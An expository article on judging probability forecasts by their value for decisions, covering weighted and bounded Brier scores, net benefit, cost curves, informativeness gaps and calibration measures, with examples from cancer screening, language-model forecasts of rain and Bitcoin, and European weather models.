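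Accuracy-first epistemologists, among them James Joyce and Richard Pettigrew, hold that a belief is better the closer it is to the truth, whether or not anyone acts on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) explains how they use this idea to argue that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability. Someone who is 60% confident of rain and 60% confident of no rain has a total squared error of 0.52 whether or not it rains. Being 50% confident of each gives 0.50 either way, so the first pair of beliefs is certain to be less accurate. Older arguments for the same conclusion showed that such a person would accept bets sure to lose money, but Joyce wanted an argument that did not depend on practical losses.

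The argument needs a strictly proper score, and Levinstein doubts that closeness to the truth alone can justify one. Absolute error is a natural measure of distance, but it gives absurd results. Suppose one ball is drawn from an urn that holds a red, a green and a blue ball. Whichever ball is drawn, a person who gives each color a probability of zero has a total absolute error of 1, which is lower than the 4/3 for a person who gives each color one third.

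Joyce's 2009 reply is that for any coherent set of probabilities, there could be evidence that makes it the only rational one to hold. Under a score that is not strictly proper, some people with such evidence would expect a different set to do at least as well and could rationally switch to it, which contradicts the assumption that only one set was rational. Alan Hájek has criticized this argument and Pettigrew has defended it. Pettigrew also derives strictly proper scores from the idea that accuracy is closeness to the ideal of full confidence in every truth and none in any falsehood. Levinstein himself allows that a purely accuracy-based justification may yet succeed.

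Since both sides end up with proper scores, the dispute matters mainly for the choice among them. Suppose an event happens after one predictor gave it 40% and another gave it 90%. A user who is certain that all her thresholds are below 10% would have acted on either forecast, so on Levinstein's account they are equally good for her. On the accuracy-first view, the 90% forecast was better, even though she could not benefit from the difference. Levinstein's account is more useful to someone who wants a predictor only to act on it, because it shows how to set the weights. The accuracy-first view is more useful where no decision is in sight, as in much of pure science. Many of its supporters favor the Brier score, but they have not agreed on a single score.

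### Building a score for a known range of thresholds

If missing an event does more harm than a false alarm, multiplying the squared error by a larger number when the event happens would reflect this, but it makes the score improper. If errors count ten times as much when the event happens, a forecaster who believes the probability is 10% gets the best expected score by reporting 53%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related problem in accuracy-first epistemology. Levinstein argues that the importance of a belief can depend on how the world turns out, and that a score which allows for this is no longer strictly proper.

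Putting the weights on thresholds avoids the problem. *Weighted Brier Score* (Zhu, Zheng and Chan, 2024) takes the weights from a *beta distribution*, a family of curves between 0 and 1 whose two parameters set where the curve peaks and how narrow it is. The spread can represent doubt about one user's threshold or real differences between users. A young cancer patient, for example, might want surgery at a 10% risk of progression and an older one only at 20%. Zhu, Zheng and Chan suggest finding the weights by showing doctors a series of patients with risk estimates and recording which patients the doctors would treat.

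In one simulation, two models distort the same correct forecasts. The first pushes forecasts above 50% towards 100%, and the second pushes forecasts below 50% towards zero. By symmetry, they have the same Brier score. When the score gives the most weight to a threshold of 20%, the first model scores 0.108, almost as good as the correct model's 0.107, and the second scores 0.123.

Another test of the method used 3,384 biopsies from 1,612 men under surveillance for prostate cancer, with some simulated variables added. Missing a progressing cancer was assumed to be seven times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, which makes the risk threshold for a biopsy 1/8. One model was well calibrated, while the other ranked patients better but overestimated low risks. Their ordinary Brier scores were 0.076 and 0.078, too close to separate statistically. With weights that peak at 1/8, the scores were 0.088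 and 0.096, so the calibrated model was clearly better.

The predictor that ranked patients better had a higher *AUC*, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with high-grade cancer gets a higher forecast than a randomly chosen patient without it. David Hand showed in 2009 that, for calibrated predictors, AUC is also based on an average loss over thresholds. But the weights in that average come from the predictor's own forecasts, so AUC weights decisions differently for each predictor being compared.

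Flores and colleagues think a beta distribution asks too much of experts, who can rarely say how spread out the thresholds are. They ask only for a lowest plausible threshold a and a highest b, and spread the weight evenly between them. The resulting *bounded-threshold Brier score* is simple to calculate. Raise every forecast below a to a, lower every forecast above b to b, and do the same to a perfect set of forecasts (1 for every event and 0 for every other case). Then

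average loss = (Brier score of the clipped forecasts − Brier score of the clipped perfect forecasts) / (2(b − a)).

Clipping changes no decision with a threshold between a and b. Outside that range it makes every predictor lead to the same actions, and subtracting the score of the clipped perfect forecasts removes the loss from those actions. (The paper's main formula omits the 2, which its appendix proof includes. The omission does not affect rankings.)

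For thresholds from 0 to 10%, A's 30% forecasts and B's 40% forecasts both become 10%. If an unprotected event counts as a loss of 1, A's average loss per case is (0.0880 − 0.0810)/0.2 = 0.035 and B's is (0.0849 − 0.0810)/0.2 = 0.019. For thresholds from 30% to 40%, A has the lower average loss, at 0.065 compared with 0.109 for B.

The bounded log score replaces the Brier scores in the formula with log scores and divides by ln(b/(1 − b)) − ln(a/(1 − a)). It suits a range such as 0.1% to 10%, where weighting all thresholds equally would give those below 1% very little influence.

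Flores and colleagues applied both to breast cancer risk, where experts disagree about the risk at which to offer the preventive drug tamoxifen. Proposed thresholds include 1.66%, 2% and 3%. They compared four models, one of which they had trained with a 2% threshold in mind. That model had by far the worst ordinary Brier score, 0.0415 against 0.0263 for each of the others. For thresholds between 1.66% and 3%, it had the best bounded Brier score, 0.00055 against 0.00066, and the best bounded log score. It still ranked first when they changed the bounds moderately. Flores and colleagues give no margins of error for these differences, so the example is better evidence that the choice of range can reverse a ranking than that this model is the one to use.

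Bounded scores are proper but not strictly proper, because they don't distinguish between forecasts above b, or between forecasts below a. A forecaster rewarded by a score with an upper bound of 10% has no reason to distinguish 15% from 90%. If the evaluator has misjudged the range, errors that matter will also go unscored. Zhu and colleagues avoid this by giving every threshold at least a little weight, which seems safer when the range is a guess.

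A user who can describe her decision more fully can use a score tailored to it. *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, by Merkle and Steyvers, describes the tailored scores that Johnstone, Jose and Winkler proposed in 2011, which are proper scores built from the decision maker's own utility function. For example, suppose a bettor at even odds splits all her money between two outcomes in proportion to their forecast probabilities. If she has put a fraction r on the outcome that occurs, her wealth is multiplied by 2r. If she values wealth by its logarithm, her utility rises by ln 2 + ln r, which is a constant minus the log score, −ln r. The method works only if the decision maker can state her utility for the results of each action, which Johnstone, Jose and Winkler concede is difficult or impossible in complex situations or when several people use the same forecast.

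### Net benefit against the Brier score

Many medical statisticians reject the Brier score in favor of net benefit. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* (Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers, 2017) makes the best-known case against the Brier score. The paper's example is a cancer that has spread in 20% of patients, where missing the spread is far worse than operating unnecessarily. One test detects 95% of the cases but correctly clears only 50% of the other patients. The other test detects 50% of the cases and correctly clears 95% of the other patients. The first three columns of numbers below come from the paper, with each test treated as a forecast of 0 or 1. The last column is the average loss from the bounded Brier score.

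| | Brier score (lower is better) | Net benefit at 5% (higher is better) | Net benefit at 20% (higher is better) | Average loss, thresholds 5–20% (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test that detects 95% | 0.41 | 0.169 | 0.090 | 0.059 |
| Test that detects 50% | 0.14 | 0.098 | 0.090 | 0.093 |
| Treat everyone | 0.80 | 0.158 | 0 | 0.100 |
| Treat no one | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.175 |

Treating no one would be disastrous for these patients, yet it gets a better Brier score than using the more sensitive test. The paper concludes that the Brier score does not measure clinical value.

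Schervish's theorem explains the result. The two tests are equally good at a threshold of exactly 20%. Below that the more sensitive test is better, and above it the other one is. The Brier score gives four fifths of its weight to thresholds above 20%, which no doctor would use for this cancer. At any single threshold t, Flores and colleagues show,

net benefit = base rate − (average loss at t)/(1 − t),

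so the two approaches always agree on which predictor is better there. Averaging the loss over 5–20% puts the sensitive test first and treating no one last, as net benefit at 5% does. They differ on treating everyone, which is better than the less sensitive test at 5% but worse at 20%.

Flores and colleagues also reran the whole simulation, which includes four prediction models, and found much the same pattern. Their figures for those models need some caution, because the model labelled well calibrated has a Brier score of 0.17, worse than the 0.15 of a version that underestimates risk. With a million simulated cases, that should not happen if the labels are right. The scores in the original paper are 0.139 and 0.154, respectively. The figures for the two tests and the two fixed policies agree with the original.

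Assel and colleagues were therefore right that the ordinary Brier score is a poor guide for these doctors, but the problem is its weights rather than proper scoring itself. Net benefit is enough if everyone accepts a single threshold. If the threshold could lie anywhere in a range, an average over that range is more useful, but it depends on what is held fixed as the threshold changes. Averaging net benefit assumes that the gain from treating a true case is the same for every patient. The bounded Brier score holds the harm of an untreated case constant and lets the burden of treatment vary. Flores and colleagues think the bounded Brier score fits prostate cancer screening better, since patients may agree on the value of survival but disagree about side effects. For thresholds t between 5% and 20%, the choice makes little difference, because the two weightings differ by a factor of 1/(1 −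 t), which only rises from 1.05 to 1.25.

The argument has not ended the dispute. Assel and Vickers (2025), in *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently*, extend the case for net benefit to another popular measure, the F score, which combines the share of cases a test detects with the share of its positive results that are correct. Hoessly defends the Brier score as a measure of how close predictions are to the true risks, but recommends reporting a measure of clinical usefulness beside it.

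### How far rankings change with the score

The choice of weights would hardly matter if all proper scores ranked real forecasters in nearly the same order. Several researchers had reported that the common scores do. Merkle and Steyvers tested whether this held for a wider set of scores, using forecasts of world events that members of the public had made on a website.

Ten people forecast the same 21 yes-or-no questions. The correlation between their ranks under the Brier score and the log score was only 0.15, where 1 would mean the same order. One forecaster came third by Brier score but last by log score, because the log score heavily penalized a few extreme forecasts that proved wrong. Another came sixth by Brier score but first under a third score, which put most of its weight on thresholds around 80%. The sample is small and some of the scores were close together, so these results show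 that rankings can change a lot, but not how often they do.

In a larger comparison, Merkle and Steyvers compared each of 624 people, who had all answered at least eight questions, with the whole group's average forecast on the same questions. By Brier score, the average beat 519 of them, an example of the "wisdom of crowds". With weights concentrated at low thresholds, around 10% on average, it beat only 333, just over half. Most of the questions asked whether something would change, such as a country's leader. The average forecast was good at predicting that things would stay the same, but it put too low a probability on the changes that did occur, and users with low thresholds lose most from that error. Merkle and Steyvers were looking for a score that would make the crowd's advantage disappear, and they do not recommend this one for general use. Still, a user with low thresholds who relied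 on the Brier score would have trusted the crowd too much.

Merkle and Steyvers advise deciding first how serious each of the two errors is relative to the other. Once they had fixed the average threshold between 20% and 80%, the spread of the weights around it made little difference to their results. The spread also mattered at more extreme thresholds, so a user with very low thresholds should check whether the ranking holds under several sets of weights. They also point out that proper scores encourage forecasters to be honest but constrain the person who picks the score far less. An evaluator who tries enough scores can often find one that ranks a favorite predictor first, which is a good reason to choose the weights before looking at the results.

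## Comparing two imperfect predictors over every decision

Nobody has to choose weights if one predictor serves every user at least as well as the other. A company that supplies forecasts to clients it has never met would want such a predictor, and it can use a simple graph to check whether one of its candidates qualifies.

### The cost curves of A and B

The graph plots the average loss from acting on a predictor against the user's threshold t, with a false alarm costing t and a miss costing 1 − t, as in the previous section. Statisticians call it a *Murphy diagram*, after the Allan Murphy who decomposed the Brier score. For predictors A and B, the curves pass through these points:

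| Threshold | 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% | 30% | 35% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: loss per 1,000 cases | 9 | 45 | 50 | 58 | 70 | 65 | 60 | 50 |
| B: loss per 1,000 cases | 9 | 19 | 34 | 58 | 94 | 109 | 124 | 50 |

At a threshold of 10%, for example, A's users lose 0.1 on each of 140 false alarms and 0.9 on each of 40 misses, for a total loss of 50.

Neither predictor is better for every user, because their loss curves cross at a threshold of 18%. Up to 2%, users of either predictor act in every case and lose the same amount. Users lose less with B between 2% and 18%, and less with A between 18% and 40%. Above 40%, nobody acts on either predictor, so the losses are equal again.

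Just above 40%, B's curve drops from 124 to 60. A user with a threshold of exactly 40% acts on B's 400 high forecasts, although the event happens in only 24% of those cases, while a user with a slightly higher threshold ignores them. A's curve has no such breaks. At a threshold of 5%, for example, acting on A's 5% forecasts produces the same loss as ignoring them, because the event happens in 5% of those cases. A break in the curve therefore indicates miscalibration.

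The Brier score is twice the area under the curve, a total that favors A and hides the fact that the curves cross.

If one curve is never above the other, every user can agree on which predictor to use. This holds even for users with many possible actions, because any decision about a yes-or-no event is equivalent to a weighted collection of threshold decisions, which is the idea behind Schervish's theorem.

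### Blackwell's order for calibrated predictors

The statistician David Blackwell studied this kind of unanimous preference in the early 1950s. Applied to forecasts, his definition calls one calibrated predictor *more informative* than another if its users do at least as well in every decision problem. Feng, Qian and Tang (2025), in *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?*, set out the standard test. For each threshold t, calculate

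S(t) = the average over all cases of max(t − forecast, 0).

The more informative predictor must have an S(t) at least as high as the other's at every t. For a calibrated predictor, S(t) is how much users reduce their loss compared with acting in every case, so the more informative predictor's loss curve must never be above the other's.

A passes this test against a forecaster who always says 10%. More generally, merging two of a calibrated predictor's groups and giving the merged group its overall frequency never makes the predictor more informative.

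Many pairs of calibrated predictors cannot be ranked at all. An example from Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, has two forecasters and ten days, here taken to be five wet and five dry:

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | yes | no | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Steady forecaster | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
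| Patchy forecaster | 100% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% | 0% |

Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated. The steady one is fairly informative every day, while the patchy one is certain on four days and uninformative on the other six. A client with a threshold of 50% makes the wrong decision on two days with the steady forecaster and on three with the patchy one. With a threshold of 10%, the steady forecaster's client acts every day and has five false alarms, while the patchy forecaster's client can safely skip two days and has three. The steady forecaster is better for thresholds between one third and two thirds, and the patchy one is better outside that range.

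Correcting B's miscalibration would not be enough to rank A and B. If B gave the frequencies that actually occurred, 0.7% and 24%, it would still be better than A at decision thresholds below 18% and worse at thresholds between 18% and 30%.

Blackwell's order says nothing about miscalibrated predictors, but one of these can still be better for everyone than a calibrated one. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and a predictor says 99% before every wet day and 1% before every dry day. It is miscalibrated, yet nobody would do better with a constant forecast of 50%. Users with thresholds from 1% to 99% make no mistakes, and those with more extreme thresholds take the same action every day under either predictor. (The introduction to the paper by Feng and colleagues claims that the 1% and 99% forecasts do worse in some decisions. The paper's own formula contradicts this, and so does the theory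 of proper scores, since moving a forecast toward what actually happens cannot worsen a proper score.)

### Three measures of the largest possible loss

When neither predictor is better for everyone, a user may still want to know how badly each choice could turn out. Three recent measures are based on a predictor's worst case over all decision problems, each comparing the predictor with a different alternative.

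*U-calibration*, which Robert Kleinberg and colleagues introduced in 2023, compares a predictor with a constant forecast of the base rate. *Calibration decision loss*, which Lunjia Hu and Yifan Wu introduced in 2024, compares a predictor with a version of itself that replaces each forecast with the true frequency. The *informativeness gap* of Feng and colleagues compares a predictor with any other, calibrated or not, and includes the other two measures as special cases.

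A search over all decision problems needs a limit on the stakes, since doubling every payoff would double the loss. Feng and colleagues require that the payoff of any one action differs by at most 1 between the two outcomes. They then prove that the gap of predictor X over predictor Y is

gap = 2 × the maximum over t of [C_X(t) − C_Y(t)],

where

C(t) = S(t) + the sum, over forecasts p up to t, of (share of cases given p) × (p − true frequency).

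The second term corrects S(t) for miscalibration. The whole expression simplifies to

C(t) = t × (share of cases with a forecast up to t) − (share of all cases that have such a forecast and in which the event happens),

which is again the saving compared with acting in every case. The gap is therefore twice the largest vertical distance by which Y's cost curve lies above X's.

The proof shows why one threshold is enough. When a user's expected payoff from the best response is plotted against the forecast, the limit on stakes means that the slope can only rise from −1 to 1. Each rise marks a threshold at which the user changes action. If the rise is spread over several thresholds, the difference between two predictors is an average of their differences at those thresholds, which cannot exceed the largest of them. The extreme case therefore puts the whole rise at one threshold. The factor of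 2 appears because the limit allows a loss of 2t for a false alarm and 2(1 − t) for a miss, twice the losses in the Murphy diagram.

B's largest advantage over A is at a threshold of 5%:

C_B = 0.05 × 0.6 − 0.004 = 0.026 and C_A = 0.05 × 0.8 − 0.040 = 0, so the gap is 0.052.

A's largest advantage over B comes just below 40%:

C_A = 0.4 × 1 − 0.100 = 0.300 and C_B = 0.4 × 0.6 − 0.004 = 0.236, so the gap is 0.128.

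| Measure | Alternative | Most a user of A can lose | Most a user of B can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-calibration | Constant forecast of 10% | 0 | 0.128 |
| Calibration decision loss | The same predictor, corrected | 0 | 0.128 |
| Informativeness gap | The other predictor | 0.052 | 0.128 |

(Kleinberg and colleagues and Hu and Wu use a stricter limit, with all payoffs between 0 and 1, so their own versions of these figures cannot be larger.)

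B gets the same figure three times because its worst case is always the user whose threshold is about 40%. She should never act, and she never would if she followed any of the three alternatives. A constant forecast of 10% would have served her as well as A, so A's largest advantage over B doesn't come from information about individual cases. B's advantage at 5% does, because B identifies 600 cases that contain only 4 events.

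The gap also ranks the two predictors correctly in Gopalan and Hu's example, where expected calibration error jumps when a predictor moves each forecast slightly from 50% toward the true outcome. The constant forecast of 50% has a gap of zero over the new predictor, while the new predictor has a gap of 0.5 over the constant, because a user with a threshold of 50% now makes no mistakes. If the forecasts had moved the wrong way, the constant would have had about as large an advantage. Feng and colleagues prove that any measure that reliably tracks the largest payoff difference must sometimes change sharply when the forecasts barely move.

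### Language models forecasting rain and Bitcoin

Feng and colleagues tested the gap on four language models from 2024 and 2025: GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Qwen-Plus. They compared all six pairs of models on ten questions, for a total of 60 comparisons. Two questions asked whether it would rain, one on a single day and the other on two days running. For these, the models received only temperature, humidity, wind speed, cloud cover and air pressure, and were told to use no other knowledge. The other eight asked whether the price of Bitcoin would close higher by at least a given amount, from $100 to $3,000 or from 0.5% to 4%, using data from earlier days. The most common of these rises occurred on 49% of days and the rarest on about 6%.

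One model was better for every user in very few comparisons. But in more than 80% of all comparisons, the smaller of the two gaps was at most 0.05, so no user of one of the models could do more than 0.05 worse than with the other. The smaller gap was at most 0.1 in essentially every pair. In nearly 60% of pairs, the larger gap was also above 0.1, which gives a clear reason to prefer one model.

Whether a tolerance of 0.05 is small depends on the problem. The smaller gap between A and B is only 0.052, but at a threshold of 5%, A's users lose more than twice as much as B's (45 versus 19 per 1,000 cases). When events are uncommon, all losses at low thresholds are small on this scale, so a difference that matters to cautious users can look negligible.

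Feng and colleagues examine two comparisons in detail. The first three columns of figures are theirs, and the last column gives the threshold at which each model has its largest advantage.

| | Brier score | Calibration error | Gap over the other model | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain on one day: Gemini | 0.232 | 0.365 | 0.215 | 65% |
| Rain on one day: Qwen | 0.252 | 0.358 | 0.082 | 23% |
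| Bitcoin up $100: Gemini | 0.284 | 0.168 | 0.118 | 67% |
| Bitcoin up $100: GPT-4o mini | 0.283 | 0.164 | 0.042 | 37% |

For rain, Gemini has the better Brier score and Qwen has a slightly lower calibration error. For Bitcoin, the two models nearly tie on both. Feng and colleagues choose Gemini in both cases because its largest advantage over Qwen is bigger than Qwen's largest advantage over it. That is sensible for a provider who knows nothing about its clients. But the rain curves cross near 50%, and Qwen is better for users with lower thresholds, such as someone who would carry an umbrella at a 23% chance of rain, so the thresholds in the last column are at least as useful as the gaps.

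Both Bitcoin models have a worse Brier score than a constant 50% forecast, which scores 0.25. Since the Brier score is twice the area under the cost curve, some users must do better with the constant forecast than with either model. It would be wise to make this comparison before asking which model is more informative.

The smaller gaps also need caution. The Bitcoin data cover only about 400 days, and chance differences tend to inflate the gap because it is a maximum over thresholds. Feng and colleagues give confidence intervals for the Brier scores and calibration errors but not for the gaps, and a gap of 0.042 could easily be noise.

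### What a sample can reveal

In principle, the gap between two predictors is easy to estimate. For each threshold, an analyst calculates C(t) from the forecasts and outcomes on record, without having to sort the forecasts into bins. Feng and colleagues prove that the number of cases needed for a margin of error ε grows in proportion to 1/ε². (The estimator printed in their theorem omits the factor of 2, so its result needs doubling.)

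Calibration decision loss is a special case of the gap, but it is much harder to estimate because the alternative is the corrected predictor, whose forecasts are the unknown true frequencies. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a perfectly calibrated predictor whose forecasts are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. In any sample, each forecast occurs only once, so its observed frequency is either 0 or 1. Replacing each forecast with its outcome would make the predictor look perfect. If the payoff is 1 minus the squared error, the loss estimated from a sample of any size is therefore at least 1/9, although the true loss is zero.

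Bairaktari and colleagues show that this obstacle is general, because no measure can both limit the loss of every user who takes the exact forecasts at face value and approach zero as the sample from a calibrated predictor grows. In 2025, Rossellini and colleagues avoided the conflict by considering only corrections that keep the forecasts in the same order. Their *cutoff calibration error* is easy to estimate, but it can miss losses from other kinds of miscalibration.

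Bairaktari and colleagues instead have the user round the forecast before acting on it, so that many cases share the same value. For example, on a grid of eighths, a forecast of 30% lies between 25% and 37.5%. The user rounds it down with probability 60% and up with probability 40%, which keeps the average at 30%, and then takes the best response to the rounded number.

Their measure, *soft-binned calibration decision loss*, is roughly the calibration decision loss of these rounded forecasts. A coarse grid adds more rounding error, while a fine one leaves too few cases at each value. The measure therefore takes the larger of the rounding error and the calibration loss for each grid of 2, 4, 8 or more steps, and uses the grid where this is smallest. If payoffs are between 0 and 1, a user who rounds this way falls short of the best reassignment of her actions in hindsight by at most four times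 the measure.

Apart from a logarithmic factor, the new measure's estimation error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n cases, and Bairaktari and colleagues prove that the error cannot shrink faster for any measure that meets both requirements. With binned expected calibration error, the best earlier option, the estimation error shrinks in proportion to 1/∛n. Halving the error therefore takes about four times as much data with the new measure and about eight times as much with the old one. In their experiments, the new measure still tracked users' losses when the best correction changed the order of the forecasts, but cutoff calibration error did not.

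Foster and Hart prove that if the calibration term of the Brier score shrinks to zero over a long series of forecasts, so does the calibration term of every bounded proper score. (This excludes the log score, which has no upper limit.) Every decision problem with bounded payoffs generates a bounded proper score, whose calibration term is exactly the regret from acting on the forecasts at face value. Being calibrated in the ordinary sense is therefore equivalent to causing no such regret for any user. The guaranteed limit on regret is proportional to the square root of the Brier term, so a calibration term of 0.0001 guarantees only that regret is at most on the order of 0.01.

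These results concern only the cost of a predictor's own miscalibration, so they cannot establish that one predictor is more useful than another.

### When neither predictor is better for everyone

If a provider can supply both forecasts, it may not need to choose between them. Clients with thresholds below 18% can use B and the rest can use A, which puts each client on the lower of the two cost curves. Clients only need to know their thresholds roughly.

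A provider that must pick one predictor can weight the decisions, as in the previous section. If clients' thresholds are spread evenly from zero up to some limit, B has the lower average loss when the limit is below about 33%, and A does when it is higher. The provider needs to know the limit precisely only if it is close to 33%.

If the provider doesn't know the weights, it can choose the predictor with the smaller maximum regret. That is 0.052 for A and 0.128 for B, so the provider would choose A. Feng and colleagues prefer Gemini by the same reasoning. But a single unlikely client can determine the choice. If no client has a threshold above 20%, B's maximum regret falls from 0.128 to 0.008, and the provider would choose B instead. It therefore helps to exclude decisions that nobody will face before calculating the maximum regret.

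The best option may be to combine the forecasts. When the patchy forecaster said 50%, it never rained if the steady one said 20% and always rained if the steady one said 80%. On the remaining days, the patchy forecaster was certain and right. Someone who had learned what each combination meant would make no mistakes, although neither forecaster is close to perfect alone.

Averaging the two numbers would lose much of this information. Guo, Li and Mu (2026), in *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts*, cite an earlier finding that averages of calibrated forecasts are generally not calibrated themselves. They also give an example in which calibration alone reveals the right combination, before anyone has looked at the weather on particular days. Over 90 days, the forecasts are:

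| | Days 1–30 | Days 31–60 | Days 61–90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Second expert | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Average of the two | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| True frequency of rain | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 |

The first expert is calibrated, so 20 of the last 30 days must be wet. The second is also calibrated, so days 31 to 90 must have 20 wet days in total. All 20 fall in the last 30 days, so days 31 to 60 must be dry. Neither expert's forecasts alone are enough to infer that those days are dry.

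Usually, though, many sets of frequencies are consistent with both experts being calibrated. For this case, Guo and colleagues propose choosing the rule with the highest guaranteed payoff across all of those sets. Linear programming can find this rule efficiently. If the experts are exactly calibrated, the rule guarantees at least as high a payoff as the best rule that relies on one expert, though it can do worse than a rule based on full knowledge of how the experts got their information. The guarantee weakens as the experts' calibration errors grow, so applying the rule to B's forecasts as they stand would not be safe.

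Records of past outcomes make the task easier and remove the need for calibrated experts. Someone using A and B can look up how often the event happened for each of the four combinations of the two forecasts, and act on that frequency. But with several predictors or finely graded forecasts, there are soon too many combinations and too few cases in each.

Foster and Hart describe the forecasts that such a combination should aim for. *Calibeating* another forecaster means scoring at least as well as that forecaster would have after perfect recalibration. The patchy forecaster calibeats the steady one under the Brier score, scoring 0.15 against 0.16, but narrowly fails to under the spherical score, which gives more weight to thresholds near 50%. A stronger condition, which prevents such reversals, is that the new forecasts are calibrated within every pair of old and new forecasts, so that the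 old forecast adds nothing once a user has heard the new one. The patchy forecaster's 50% days fail this condition because the steady forecaster's number shows which of them will be wet. Forecasts that meet it are at least as good as the old ones under every bounded proper score, and hence for every user with bounded payoffs. Foster and Hart prove that a forecaster who hears the other's forecast first can come as close as desired to meeting the condition in the long run, whatever the outcomes, by running a separate calibration procedure for each value of the other's forecast.

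## Measuring decision value on real forecasts

Anyone with a record of past forecasts and outcomes can calculate what each predictor would have cost a particular user. In the invented record of 1,000 cases, where protection costs 1 and an unprotected event costs 10, A's client paid 600 and B's paid 440. But a real record is a sample, and the next 1,000 cases could give a different result.

### A test on past cases

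The user should write down her costs, her decision rule and any limit on capacity before she looks at results. She then gathers cases for which every candidate gave a forecast before anyone knew the outcome. For a language model, these should be events that happened after its training data ends, since that data may include the outcomes of earlier ones. She applies the decision rule to each candidate's forecasts, adds up the costs and compares the totals.

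This calculation assumes that the action does not change the event. Covering a crop does not stop a frost, so we can work out the loss from either choice using the record. But if doctors treated the patients with high forecast risk, nobody knows how those patients would have done without treatment, so losses added up from the record can be wrong.

The result also needs a confidence interval. A common method, the *bootstrap*, draws cases at random from the record, with repeats allowed, until the new sample is as large as the original. The analyst calculates the cost difference for thousands of such samples and takes the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. Cases with a common cause, such as neighboring farms on the same night, should be drawn together, because treating them as independent makes the interval too narrow.

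Comparing candidates on the same cases usually makes the test more sensitive. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Claude Opus 4.1 had a Brier score of 0.183 on recent events (95% interval 0.173 to 0.193), and the newer Opus 4.6 scored 0.192 (0.181 to 0.203). These intervals overlap, but the older model did better on the questions they shared, and the interval for that difference excludes zero. Models tend to do badly on the same surprising events, with an average correlation of 0.62 between two models' errors, and this shared variation cancels when one model's scores are subtracted from the other's.

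### How uncertain B's saving is

B's client spends 200 more than A's on protection but loses 360 less on unprotected events, for a net saving of 160. The forecasts directly determine the spending on protection. The losses depend on chance, and the difference between them comes from A's 40 misses compared with B's 4.

A count of uncommon events typically varies from sample to sample by about its own square root. If no event is a miss for both predictors, the standard error of the saving is therefore

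10 × √(40 + 4) ≈ 66,

and the 95% interval runs from about 30 to 290. B is very probably better for this client, but the saving could be small or almost twice the measured figure. If B's 4 misses were all among A's 40, they would cancel, and the standard error would fall to 60.

With a tenth of the cases, the expected saving is 16 and its standard error is 21. In about three in ten such samples, B would show no saving. The precision of the estimate depends on the number of costly events rather than the number of forecasts, and 100 cases contain only about ten events. The client would need about 1,350 cases for an 80% chance that the 95% interval excludes zero.

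### Expected and incurred costs

A forecast also lets its user estimate what her decision will cost. Zhao and colleagues introduced *decision calibration* in 2021, which means that the cost she expects from her chosen action, based on the forecast, matches the cost she then incurs. *Evaluating Weather Forecasts from a Decision Maker's Perspective* (Raeth and Ludwig, 2025) calls the absolute difference between the two costs the *cost gap*.

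A predictor can be useful for decisions without being fully calibrated. A temperature forecast can be badly wrong about how hot a summer day will be without misleading a farmer who worries only about frost. Accuracy matters most near the temperatures at which the better action changes.

A client who takes A's forecasts at face value expects to pay 600 and does. B's client expects to pay 520, made up of 400 for protection and 120 for unprotected events, but pays only 440. A therefore has perfect decision calibration and B has a cost gap of 80, even though B's client pays 160 less. The forecaster who always gives the base rate also has no cost gap. A small gap helps a user plan a budget, but she should choose a predictor by the cost she incurs.

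### Frost, heat and wind power

Raeth and Ludwig compared two weather models on decisions in Europe, using forecasts for 2021 up to 15 days ahead. One, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, runs a physical simulation of the atmosphere many times from slightly different starting conditions to produce an *ensemble* of possible outcomes. The other, ArchesWeatherGen (Arches), is a machine-learning model that generates its ensemble from patterns in past weather. Each ensemble had 50 members, and the share of members with frost, for example, serves as the probability of frost. Earlier work had compared ensembles by relative economic value, but Raeth and Ludwig wanted to cover decisions with more complicated costs. They found no published cost functions for such decisions, so they wrote their own.

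In the frost decision, a farmer chooses whether to protect plants that die at a certain temperature and are safe three degrees above it. Raeth and Ludwig varied this temperature and the relative cost of the two errors. They also scored the forecasts with the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS), which extends the Brier score to a whole distribution. The two models had similar CRPS, though Arches was slightly worse at 7 and 10 days ahead. Arches had the smaller cost gap for plants that die only in severe cold, but its advantage shrank or reversed for more sensitive plants. Changing the cost ratio had a similar effect, and incurred costs broadly followed the same pattern.

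The heat decision was whether to protect vulnerable people. The models again had nearly the same CRPS, but Arches did better as the dangerous temperature rose, especially around the Mediterranean. Its advantage in incurred costs was smaller. When the dangerous temperature was 36°C, costs were identical under both models in many parts of central Europe, because neither model led anyone to take precautions there.

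A wind power operator promises to deliver between 10% and 100% of capacity, or switches the turbines off, and pays a penalty for any shortfall. One day ahead, when most trading takes place, Arches had a slightly worse CRPS for wind speed but led to slightly lower costs. This may be because the turbines in the study produce no power below 3 meters per second and full power between 13 and 23, so an error within either range worsens the CRPS without costing the operator anything.

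The differences for wind power were small, and Raeth and Ludwig give no intervals for them. They also checked each model against a different record of the actual weather, so part of any difference may come from the records. A year of forecasts for neighboring places also contains far fewer independent cases than forecasts. The study is good evidence that a ranking can change with the task, but a farmer would need a test with her own costs to choose between these models.

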